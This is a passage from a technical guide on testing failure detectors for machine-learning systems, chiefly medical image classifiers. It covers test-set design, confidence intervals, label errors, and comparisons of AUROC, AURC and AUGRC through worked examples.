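| Another site | 0.8% | 23.1% | not tested |
| Unseen subtypes | 49.3% | not tested | 12.1% |

In a task with only two possible answers, benign and malignant, about half of the accepted answers on unseen subtypes of skin lesion were wrong on average. If such lesions made up 1% of a mixed test set, these errors would barely change the overall result. Developers should therefore report results for each source of test data separately.

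Reporting results separately can also change which detector looks best. On one collection of small photographs, Jaeger and colleagues compared the softmax score with a score based on distance from the training data. The distance score had a slightly better AURC on similar-looking unseen classes (0.219 against 0.238) but a much worse one on unseen subtypes (0.158 against 0.070). Even a single source can be too broad a category. Bungert and colleagues found that one detector beat all the others on skin images from one hospital but fell behind on images from another.

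However, results per source do not determine how a detector will perform on a mixture. The failure AUROC of a mixed test set also compares failures from one source with correct outputs from another, and a score can rank cases well within each source but badly between them. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 confidence scores in pairs, using a language model's saved answers to four sets of questions. In 239 pairs, one score beat the other on every set, but in 66 of those pairs some mixture of the sets reversed the order. In a similar test on photographs with four families of corruption, no mixture reversed any of the 15 consistent wins. A developer who plans to use one threshold for all sources should therefore also test the detector on the mixture expected in use.

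#### Scoring unseen classes

A test on unseen classes normally combines ordinary images with images from those classes. The model gets some of the ordinary images wrong, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend removing these before scoring.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays, 500 of which its AI system misreads, and adds 1,000 images of a kind the system has never seen. In the traditional test of out-of-distribution detection, the detector should flag the 1,000 new images and accept all the X-rays. Flagging a misread X-ray therefore counts as a false alarm, even though the detector is meant to catch such errors. If the 500 misread X-rays counted as failures instead, the result would partly measure how well the detector finds ordinary mistakes. Excluding them from this test avoids both problems and leaves 1,000 certain failures to compare with 9,500 correct outputs. The misread X-rays still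 count in the separate test on ordinary cases.

Images used to represent unseen classes must not contain objects from known classes. *In or Out?* examined the collections that researchers commonly use for this purpose with ImageNet models, and found that in some of them more than half of the images contained such an object. A model can classify one of these images correctly, yet the test counts its answer as a failure.

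#### Artificial and easy failures

Some researchers add failures to the test set by damaging correct outlines or by taking outputs from a weaker model. Zenk and colleagues advise against this because the real model may never produce such failures. The added failures also can't be used to test detectors that rely on the model's inner workings, since the model did not produce those outputs. Realistic artificial images avoid both problems because the real model processes them.

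Real failures can be too easy to detect as well. In the polyp study, Gupta and Singla reported a failure AUROC of 0.960 for their best detector on 1,223 images. But in 177 of the 236 failures, the network had marked no polyp, although every image contained one. A one-line check for an empty outline would have caught these failures, which were three quarters of the total. When Gupta and Singla removed those 177 images, their detector's AUROC fell to 0.876. The AUROC of a rival method, which runs the network on slightly altered versions of the image and counts how often it marks no polyp, fell from 0.905 to 0.621.

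### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of failures in the test set, not the total number of cases. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this precision as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to provide such intervals when they submit AI-based medical devices.

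One common method for a simple proportion is the Wilson interval. If a detector catches a share p of n failures, and z is 1.96, the interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies it to detectors that catch 90% of the failures in tests of different sizes. The last two columns show how many cases a developer would need to collect, on average, to find that many failures.

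| Failures caught | 95% interval | Cases at a 5% error rate | Cases at a 1% error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of failures, so halving it takes about four times as many failures. Detector A caught 400 of 500, which gives an interval of 76% to 83%. Its false alarm rate of 6.3% has a much narrower interval, 5.8% to 6.8%, because it was measured on 9,500 correct outputs. Removing the empty outlines left the polyp study with only 59 failures. A detector that caught 53 of them would have an interval of 80% to 95%.

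Showing that a detector catches nearly all failures requires a test set with even more of them. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that the detection rate is at least 99%. A detector with a true rate of exactly 99% would catch all of n failures with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The hospital therefore needs about 300 failures, with none missed, to support the claim at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the highest miss rate the hospital can tolerate, here 0.01, gives approximately the same number.

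Finding 300 failures takes about 6,000 cases if the model's error rate is 5%, but about 30,000 if it is 1%. Testing failure detection on a more accurate model therefore requires more cases, and an expert may have to label every one.

Such a test is also hard to pass. A detector with a true detection rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching 300 failures in a row. If the hospital decides in advance to allow one miss, it needs about 475 failures instead of 300. The two-sided Wilson interval is somewhat stricter. Its lower bound is 98.7% for 300 out of 300 and 99.24% for 500 out of 500, a case that Movahhedrad and colleagues report.

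These numbers apply to each source of failure separately, and they assume that failures are independent, so fifteen corrupted copies of one X-ray do not count as fifteen cases. A developer can find failures faster by collecting difficult cases, but the detection rate then applies only to those cases.

### Wrong reference labels

If the reference label is wrong and the model is right, the test records a failure. The model may well be confident, in which case the detector accepts the prediction and the test records a silent failure. Bungert and colleagues found a skin lesion that their model had confidently classified as benign, contrary to the label. They suggested that the training data might lack such lesions, or that the image had "simply a wrong label".

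A few wrong labels can distort the result considerably. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 10,000 X-rays have the wrong reference label, and the model reads all 50 correctly and confidently. The test then counts 550 failures instead of 500, and detector A's measured detection rate falls from 80% to 73%. If a better model made only 100 real mistakes and its detector caught 80 of them, the same 50 wrong labels would reduce the measured rate from 80% to 53%.

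Label errors are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found them in widely used test sets, and *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) found real ones in object detection test sets. *AQuA* (2023) warns that label errors can mislead developers choosing between models.

Automatic searches for wrong labels still need expert review. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a leading method, which flags cases where a model gives the recorded label a low probability and another class a high one. Silent failures fit the same pattern, so deleting every flagged case would remove the failures that the test most needs. An expert therefore has to check each flagged case without seeing the model's answer. Experts make mistakes too,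 and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can introduce new errors.

Reviewing only the cases where the model and the label disagree would also bias the test in the model's favour. It would correct labels that wrongly count against the model but leave wrong labels that match its mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agree gives an estimate of how many such mistakes remain.

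### Keeping the test data separate

Developers should use separate sets of labelled cases to choose a detector's settings and to test it. Gupta and Singla picked the threshold that best separated failures from correct outlines on their 1,223 test images, and reported a detection rate of 89% on the same images. The threshold partly fits chance features of that set, so the rate on new images would probably be lower. Their AUROC figures do not have this problem because AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

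In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) chose every setting of their detector using ordinary photographs, then froze it before testing it on corrupted and unfamiliar ones. The detector, which adds a distance measure to the softmax score, matched or beat the softmax score alone in 382 of 385 such tests.

Test images can also be too similar to the training images. Dario and colleagues divided their training data by runway, not by image, because pictures of the same runway are nearly alike. They trained the network on 22 runways, adjusted it on 5 others and tested it on a further 79. For X-rays, the equivalent is to keep all images of one patient in the same set. Otherwise the model may do well on patients whose images it was trained on, and the test will contain fewer failures than will occur in the hospital, and different ones.

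Developers often cannot tell whether a language model's training data included the test questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several ways to check, and just over 60% of the outcomes were correct. It is safer to use questions written after the model was trained.

### Retesting after an update

A new version of the model makes different mistakes, so a detection rate measured on the old version no longer applies. Developers can usually keep the test cases and their reference labels, but they have to run the new model on them and work out again which outputs are failures. If the new model is more accurate, the old test set may contain too few failures to measure detection reliably. Developers also tend to keep changes that score well on the test set, which turns it into tuning data over repeated use, so they need to add fresh cases.

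An update can affect the detector even if it leaves every answer the same. Jaeger and colleagues found this when they lowered the precision with which the computer stores numbers. Many high softmax values then round to exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank those cases. For one network, which was right on 98.8% of a set of small photographs, the failure AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the standard 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers.

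Developers who rent a model from another company may not know that it has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes users of OpenAI's GPT-4 reporting in March 2023 that the model followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no automatic monitoring had raised an alert. A hospital that rents a model could rerun a fixed set of labelled cases on a schedule and repeat the full test of the detector whenever the answers or confidence scores change.

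## Choosing a metric

Once developers have labelled every output in the test set as correct or as a failure, they can rank the outputs by confidence score and measure how well the ranking separates failures from correct outputs. Many metrics measure this separation, and which of two detectors scores better can depend on the metric. Some metrics describe a detector at a single threshold. Others average over all thresholds, which helps developers compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold.

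### Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

A detector that flags every output has a detection rate of 100%, so a fair comparison holds the false alarm rate constant. To compare detectors at a false alarm rate of 20%, developers set each detector's threshold so that it flags 20% of the correct outputs, then compare the detection rates. A hospital can then see what share of failures each detector would catch at that false alarm rate.

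The comparison holds only at the chosen false alarm rate. In the worked example, the model reads 9,500 X-rays correctly, so a rate of 20% means 1,900 unnecessary reviews, about three times as many as detector A causes. A hospital that cannot handle that many reviews needs to compare the detectors at a lower rate, where a different one may be better.

Readers also have to check which class a paper calls "positive". Most papers report a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR), but they disagree about what counts as a positive. Bernhardt and colleagues treat correct outputs as positive, so their "FPR at 80% TPR" is the share of failures that a detector misses at a 20% false alarm rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, treats wrong predictions as positive. Under that convention, the same phrase would mean the false alarm rate at an 80%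 detection rate. Detector A gets quite different figures under the two conventions:

| | Failures are positive | Correct outputs are positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| TPR | 80% (failures flagged) | 93.7% (correct outputs accepted) |
| FPR | 6.3% (correct outputs flagged) | 20% (failures accepted) |

### Failure AUROC

The remaining metrics are easiest to compare on a small test. Suppose a model produces ten outputs, two of them wrong, and a developer ranks all ten by each of two confidence scores, P and Q, with the most confident output at rank 1. P puts the wrong outputs at ranks 1 and 10, and Q puts them at ranks 5 and 6.

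To find the failure AUROC, the developer pairs each failure with each correct output:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (failures × correct outputs)

Pairing each of the two failures with each of the eight correct outputs gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. With score P, the failure at rank 10 is below all eight correct outputs and the failure at rank 1 is above all of them, so 8 pairs are in the right order. With score Q, each failure is below four correct outputs, so 8 pairs are again in the right order. Both scores have a failure AUROC of 8/16 = 0.5, no better than chance.

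Failure AUROC stays the same no matter which class counts as positive. It does not depend directly on the model's error rate, so it cannot show how many failures will go undetected. It can also hide differences that matter in use. A reviewer with time to check only one of the ten outputs would see a failure when using score P but a correct output when using score Q.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, and *recall* is another name for the detection rate. Detector A flags 1,000 X-rays, 400 of them failures, so its precision is 40%. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Researchers usually summarize the area under it by *average precision* (AP):

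AP = Σ (increase in recall at each threshold) × (precision at that threshold)

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, favours this area because failures are much rarer than normal behaviour. Even a low false alarm rate can then produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the X-ray model got 1% of cases wrong instead of 5%, and its detector had the same detection and false alarm rates as detector A. The detector would flag 80 failures and about 625 correct readings, a precision of 11%. Radiologists would notice that a larger share of the alarms were false, even though the detection rate and false alarm rate had not changed.

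However, precision is a poor basis for comparing detectors on different models. In this example it fell from 40% to 11%, although the detector was just as good at telling failures from correct outputs. Jaeger and colleagues note that average precision, with failures counted as positives, is typically highest at the start of a model's training, when the model still makes many mistakes.

Average precision also changes with the choice of positive class, and the change can reverse a comparison:

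| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| AP, failures are positive | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| AP, correct outputs are positive | 0.77 | 0.88 |

With failures as positives, the calculation starts from the least confident output, which is a failure under score P, and this improves P's result. With correct outputs as positives, it starts from the most confident output, which is also a failure under P, and this worsens P's result.

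### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows what happens as the system accepts more and more outputs, starting with the most confident. If it accepts the top k of N outputs, the coverage is k/N and the selective risk is

R(k) = failures among the top k / k

For the two scores, the curves cross:

| Outputs accepted | Coverage | Failures accepted, P | Selective risk, P | Failures accepted, Q | Selective risk, Q |
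|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

A hospital should choose score Q if it wants to automate only the safest 40% of cases, and score P if it wants to automate 90%.

Developers can use the curve to find the risk at a given coverage or the coverage at a given risk. *ShiftGuard* reports the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), which deals with identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets a tolerable error rate and looks for the threshold that accepts the most identifications without exceeding it.

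A poor result on this curve may come from the model rather than the detector. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and the system accepts a share c, accuracy on the accepted cases cannot exceed p/c, even with a perfect confidence score. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first check. The paper's eight small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of patients with very rare diseases. Even if a perfect confidence score had accepted only a tenth of those patients, accuracy could not have exceeded 46%. The hospital's X-ray model has a similar limit at high coverage. If radiologists can review only 100 of the 10,000 X-rays, at least 400 of the 500 failures will get through, and the selective risk cannot fall below 4%.

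### AURC and AUGRC

To compare two whole curves by a single number, researchers usually take the area under them. For risk–coverage curves, this is the AURC:

AURC = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

The metric is 0.303 for score P and 0.149 for score Q. Lower is better, so Q is about twice as good by this metric, although both scores have the same failure AUROC and the model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

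AUGRC, the area under the *generalized* risk–coverage curve, uses the silent failure rate in place of the selective risk. If G(k) is the number of failures among the top k outputs divided by all N outputs, then G(0) = 0 and

AUGRC = (1/N) × the sum of [G(k−1) + G(k)] / 2 for k = 1 to N

Averaging each pair of neighbouring values in this way is called the trapezoid rule. With score P, the silent failure rate rises to 0.1 at the first output, stays there until the ninth, and ends at 0.2. With score Q, it stays at 0 for four outputs, then climbs to 0.2 by the sixth. The area is 0.10 for both scores.

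AURC and AUGRC differ because AURC averages selective risk, which divides the number of failures by the number of accepted outputs. When the system accepts only one output and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100%, and this value has the same weight in the average as any other. A failure at rank t adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) / N to AURC and (N − t + ½) / N² to AUGRC. In a test of 10,000 cases, a failure at rank 1 therefore adds 14 times as much to AURC as a failure at rank 5,000, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

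#### How AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking

AUGRC depends only on the model's accuracy (acc) and the failure AUROC. This follows from summing the contributions of the F failures. A failure at rank t has N − t outputs ranked below it. Summed over all failures, N − t counts every pair in which a failure outranks a correct output, plus each of the F(F − 1)/2 pairs of failures once. The extra half in each failure's contribution adds F/2 in total, so the pairs of failures and the halves together come to F²/2.

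The number of pairs in which a failure outranks a correct output is (1 − AUROC) × F × (N − F). Dividing everything by N² gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

The first term comes from ranking some failures too high. The second term remains even with a perfect ranking, because the system still accepts failures once the threshold is low enough.

By this formula, AUGRC is half the probability that two cases drawn at random are both failures, or that one is a failure and ranks above the other, which is correct. For score P, that probability is 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.20, so AUGRC is 0.10. Traub and colleagues, who proposed AUGRC, derive the same formula by calculus but leave out the "half" when they describe it in words.

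### Scoring the detector alone or with the model

Researchers disagree about whether a metric for failure detection should include the model's accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that it should not, because a better model would then make its detector look better. On CT scans, they found an accuracy of 90.2% for a single network and 92.1% for an ensemble. If both had a failure AUROC of 0.85, the ensemble's AUGRC would be 0.014 and the single network's 0.018 (lower is better), although the ensemble's confidence score would rank failures no better.

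Jaeger and colleagues reply that measuring detection alone can favour a method that makes the model worse. Many methods change how the model is trained or how it computes its answers, so each method has its own set of failures to detect. If a method causes new failures that are easy to spot, its failure AUROC goes up.

For example, suppose the X-ray model is 95% accurate and its confidence score has a failure AUROC of 0.80. The hospital then switches to a training method that produces 500 more wrong readings, all with lower confidence scores than any correct reading. The old failures still have an AUROC of about 0.80 and the new ones have an AUROC of 1, so the overall AUROC rises to 0.90.

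| | Old training | New training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUGRC | 0.0108 | 0.0140 |

The hospital gains nothing from the new method, even though its failure AUROC is much better. At every threshold that leaves some of the new failures unflagged, more wrong reports go out than before. If the threshold is high enough to flag them all, radiologists have 500 extra failures to correct. AUGRC rises by about 30%, which correctly shows that the system as a whole is worse.

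#### The ConfidNet example

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case in their own benchmark. *ConfidNet* is a second network that takes the classifier's inner representation of an image and estimates the probability the classifier gave the true class. Its developers had reported that it detects failures better than *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Jaeger and colleagues, using 50 runs, confirmed this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate. The AUGRC figures in the table come from a later study by Traub and colleagues, which used the same benchmark.

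| | ConfidNet | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| AURC | 0.0727 | 0.0670 |
| AUGRC | 0.0575 | 0.0531 |

In the AUGRC formula, ConfidNet's better ranking lowers the first term by about 0.0014, but the additional mistakes raise the second by about 0.0056. Someone choosing a complete system should therefore prefer Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet ranked the failures of its own classifier better, so the example does not show that it is the worse detector. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, Monte Carlo dropout again did better, but by a much smaller margin, with an AURC of 0.00523 compared with 0.00532 for ConfidNet.

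#### When each approach is right

If developers compare several confidence scores on one fixed model, the accuracy is the same for all of them, so AUGRC and failure AUROC must rank them in the same order. Reporting both metrics adds no independent evidence about which score is best. Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing scores this way where possible, as Bernhardt and colleagues tried to do.

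The choice of metric matters when a method changes the model's answers. A joint metric is then the right one for choosing a system, because silent failures affect patients whatever their cause. Publishing accuracy and failure AUROC alongside it helps readers see why one system is better than another.

A joint metric also has to weigh accuracy against ranking. Jaeger and colleagues regard the weighting in AURC as meaningful because it comes from averaging over all thresholds. But this average gives 5% coverage as much weight as 90% coverage, and few systems are equally likely to operate at both. The weighting is a convention for comparing methods in general, and a hospital that knows the coverage at which its system will operate does not need it.

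### The case for AUGRC

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric for failure detection in their 2022 paper. Three of its four authors then joined Traub and others in the 2024 paper, which recommends replacing it with AUGRC. Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It depends on both the model's performance and the quality of the ranking.
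2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. Its measure of ranking quality has a simple meaning, as with AUROC.
4. It works with any confidence score, including scores that are not probabilities.
5. It works with other definitions of error, such as 1 minus the Dice score.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC fails the first because it leaves out the model's accuracy. AURC meets the first but fails the second and third. A third score in the ten-output example, R, shows how badly AURC can fail. R is paired with a worse model that makes three mistakes, and R puts those mistakes at ranks 4, 5 and 6.

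| | Score P | Score Q | Score R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ranks of the failures | 1, 10 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

Score R has a less accurate model and a worse ranking than score P, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with 20 outputs and found a real one on CIFAR-10, where one system had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC.

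In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, with test images similar to the training data, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. Both metrics gave stable rankings across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the difference.

A change in rank can reflect a difference too small to matter. On BREEDS, a dataset of photographs in 13 broad categories, Monte Carlo dropout ranked third by AURC but seventh by AUGRC. Its AUGRC was 0.00689, compared with 0.00686 for the fourth-ranked method, a difference of 3 silent failures per 100,000 cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. The study shows that AURC and AUGRC can lead to different choices, but not that the wrong choice would usually do much harm.

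The five requirements also do not settle the earlier dispute, because Bernhardt and colleagues reject the assumption behind the first one, that the model and the detector should share a score.

### Do confident errors deserve extra weight?

AUGRC already gives more weight to confident errors, which are arguably the most dangerous because the system accepts them at almost any threshold. The need to penalize them is therefore not in itself a reason to choose AURC. Among 10 cases ranked by confidence, AUGRC counts a failure at rank 1 at every level of coverage and a failure at rank 10 only at the last. AURC adds a further penalty because it divides by the number of accepted cases, even when that number is small. In a test of 10,000 X-rays, the first few values in its average describe a hospital that automates one, two or three reports.

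The extra penalty would make sense if a wrong report did more harm when the model was more confident. When reports go out automatically, a patient with a missed pneumonia is no worse off if the model's confidence was 0.99 than if it was 0.90. A confident error could do more harm if a doctor sees the score and trusts it, but nothing suggests that the harm would match the penalties AURC assigns. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows that AURC can be rewritten as an average loss that weights some cases more than others, so anyone who uses AURC adopts those weights, whether or not they suit the task.

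Label errors are another reason to be cautious about AURC, because it gives the most weight to the failures that are most likely to be errors in the test itself. In the CIFAR-10 example, the system with the misleading AURC had 446 failures, but only a few confident ones accounted for its poor result. The first four caused the peaks in its selective risk at coverages up to about 27%. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident failures of both systems and found that the images were very ambiguous or mislabeled.

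AUGRC is therefore the better default. If a system will accept only its most confident outputs, developers can measure the selective risk at that coverage or, as Traub and colleagues suggest, calculate AUGRC over only the relevant range. If some failures do more harm than others, developers can give each failure a *loss* that reflects its severity and average the losses instead of counting failures. This works with AURC and AUGRC but not with failure AUROC, which requires every output to be classed as either right or wrong.

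The choice of loss can also affect which confidence score is best. In the study of molecules by Jürgens and colleagues, the model predicts a molecule's structural features and then uses them to search a list of candidates. Uncertainty about the candidates worked best when a failure meant missing the right molecule, while uncertainty about the features worked best when the loss measured how far the predicted features were from the true ones.

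### Excess and normalized AURC

*Excess AURC* is an attempt to remove the model's accuracy from AURC. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect ranking would give:

excess AURC = AURC − optimal AURC

For a large test set, the optimal AURC is (1 − acc) + acc × ln(acc), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Better than Average* (2026), a study of uncertainty in image segmentation, uses excess AURC on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the model's absolute performance. Traub and colleagues dispute this, citing Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva. A random confidence score has an excess AURC of about 0.049 when the model's accuracy is 95% and 0.095 when it is 90%, although the score is equally useless in both cases.

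Cattelan and Silva proposed a normalized version, NAURC, which divides excess AURC by the excess AURC that a random score would get. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1 at any accuracy. NAURC still gives heavy weight to confident errors, as AURC does. In the ten-output example, NAURC is 1.61 for score P and 0.70 for score Q, so P appears much worse than chance and Q appears better, although both have a failure AUROC of exactly 0.5.

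Normalizing AUGRC in the same way gives a metric equivalent to failure AUROC. Subtracting the optimal value from AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), and dividing this difference by its value for a random score leaves 2 × (1 − AUROC). Anyone who wants AUGRC without the effect of the model's accuracy can therefore use failure AUROC.

Researchers have not settled on one metric since Traub and colleagues published their proposal. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC, while *ShiftGuard* and Chapagai and colleagues report AURC and failure AUROC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compared several metrics on malware detectors. AUGRC and excess AURC had a rank correlation of 0.91, so switching to AUGRC would have changed the order of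 the results only modestly in this application. NAURC closely followed failure AUROC. The study kept excess AURC and interpreted it together with a measure of the classifier's own performance.

### Calculation details that change the result

Two papers can report different AURC values for the same outputs. The formula above averages the selective risk over every possible number of accepted cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) instead uses the trapezoid rule, starting from the first accepted case. This gives 0.270 instead of 0.303 for score P, and 0.155 instead of 0.149 for score Q. Such differences would matter less in a large test, but AURC values are only safe to compare when they were computed with the same code.

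Tied confidence scores can also distort AURC. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public program for computing it put tied cases in an arbitrary order, which added noise, especially when many scores were exactly 0 or 1. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favoured methods that gave many cases the same top confidence score. *ShiftGuard* avoids the first problem by using the expected selective risk when tied cases are ordered at random.

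Ties also affect measurements at a single coverage. Jiang and colleagues tested Exomiser, a program that ranks possible genetic causes of a patient's disease, and measured its accuracy on the 10% of cases with the highest scores. All of these came from a block of 228 tied cases, so the apparent accuracy of 2.2% depended on how the computer had sorted the file.

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, warns against computing AUGRC by adding up G(1) to G(N) without averaging neighbouring values. This shortcut adds the error rate divided by 2N to the result, which would raise it from 0.10 to 0.11 for scores P and Q. The addition is larger for less accurate models, so it can change which of two systems scores better.

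Kuboyama also shows that comparing detectors takes more labels than comparing models. If two models give the same answer to a case, its label cannot affect which model is more accurate, so developers can save money by labelling only the cases on which the models disagree. This does not work for AUGRC, because a shared mistake counts for more in the system that is more confident about it. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the disagreements were always enough to find the more accurate model, but never enough to find the one with the better AUGRC. In ten tests with image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the lowest AUGRC took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Finding one within 0.0005 of the lowest still took 50% to 67%.

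### Matching the metric to the question

Metrics that average over all thresholds suit research on methods, when nobody yet knows which threshold the system will use, but they are a weak basis for approving a particular system. In one experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method had the best area under its risk curve because it did well at coverages of 50% to 70%, yet it was worse than its rivals at 80%.

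Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they tested a program that links disease names in medical texts to database entries. They compared two confidence scores, the score of the best match and its lead over the runner-up. The lead had the higher failure AUROC, 0.793 against 0.743. Yet among the 10% of cases with the highest confidence, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher with the best-match score. The interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 17.5 points, so the data were insufficient to establish which score was better at 10% coverage, even though the lead was clearly better overall.

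A developer preparing a detector for release should therefore report its performance at the planned threshold, with confidence intervals, and use the averages only to narrow down the candidates. None of these metrics accounts for how serious a missed failure or a false alarm is, unless the developer includes this in the loss, so they cannot determine the threshold by themselves.

| Question | Metric | What to check |
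|---|---|---|
| How many failures will the detector catch for the false alarms we can afford? | Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate | Which class the paper calls positive |
| How many of the flagged outputs will be failures? | Precision at the planned threshold | Whether the error rate in use matches the test |
| How likely is an accepted output to be wrong? | Selective risk at the planned coverage | The lowest risk that the model's accuracy allows |
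| How many cases can we automate at a tolerable risk? | Coverage at a target selective risk | Whether the threshold comes from separate data |
| How many failures will get through among all cases? | Silent failure rate at the planned threshold | How many cases go to the fallback |
| Which confidence score best ranks the failures of one fixed model? | Failure AUROC | Whether every score uses the same model outputs |
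| Which combination of model and detector is better over all thresholds? | AUGRC | Accuracy and failure AUROC separately |
| How does a new method compare with published AURC results? | AURC | The same code, and the labels of the most confident failures |

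## How detectors work and what comparisons have found

Detectors differ mainly in where their confidence score comes from. The simplest use probabilities the model has already computed, such as the highest softmax probability. Others run the model several times, examine its inner layers, train a second network, or check the conditions in which the system is working. These take more work to build or more computation to run, so a tester needs to know whether they catch failures that the highest softmax probability misses.

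### Output probabilities

The softmax baseline uses only the highest probability, but two similar scores also take the other classes into account. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable, so an entropy-based detector flags outputs with high entropy. DOCTOR, a method from 2021, adds up the squares of the probabilities, and the sum is close to 1 when one class has nearly all the probability.

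The X-ray from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. Suppose another X-ray has 0.786, 0.107 and 0.107:

| | Highest probability | Entropy | Sum of squares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First X-ray | 0.786 | 0.621 | 0.650 |
| Second X-ray | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.641 |

The softmax baseline ranks the two predictions equally, but entropy and DOCTOR rank the first as slightly more certain. With only two classes, the three scores always give the same order. Even with ten classes, *ShiftGuard* found that the highest probability and entropy detected failures almost equally well, with failure AUROCs of 0.9230 and 0.9233.

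These scores need almost no extra computation, but none of them can catch a mistake when the model gives the wrong answer nearly all the probability. They are also unreliable for inputs from classes absent from the training data, because the softmax probabilities add up to 1 even if every available answer is wrong.

### Several predictions for one case

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles produce several sets of probabilities for the same case. The detector can average the sets and use the highest average probability as its confidence score, or it can measure how much the sets differ.

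Suppose three networks sort X-rays into two classes, and they give one X-ray probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 of being "normal". The average is 0.7. All three networks give another X-ray 0.7, so the average is the same although the networks agree. *Mutual information* distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, which is 0.19 for the first X-ray and 0 for the second.

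An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing as a single network, both to train and to run. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network but has to run it many times for each input. Neither method catches a mistake that all the networks or runs make confidently, for example because they all rely on the same misleading pattern learned from the training data.

### Distance from the training data

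Just before its final layer, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called *features*. Distance-based detectors compare a new image's features with those of the training images.

TrustScore divides an image's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If these distances are 6 and 3, the score is 2. If they are 3 and 6, the score is 0.5, which means the image is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

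The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for how much each feature normally varies and for features that vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has one of 10, a difference of 5 is very unusual for the first but ordinary for the second.

*Box abstraction*, which *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced for this purpose, works in four steps:

1. Collect the features of the training images in each class.
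2. Divide them into groups of similar images.
3. Record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each group. These limits form a box with as many dimensions as there are features.
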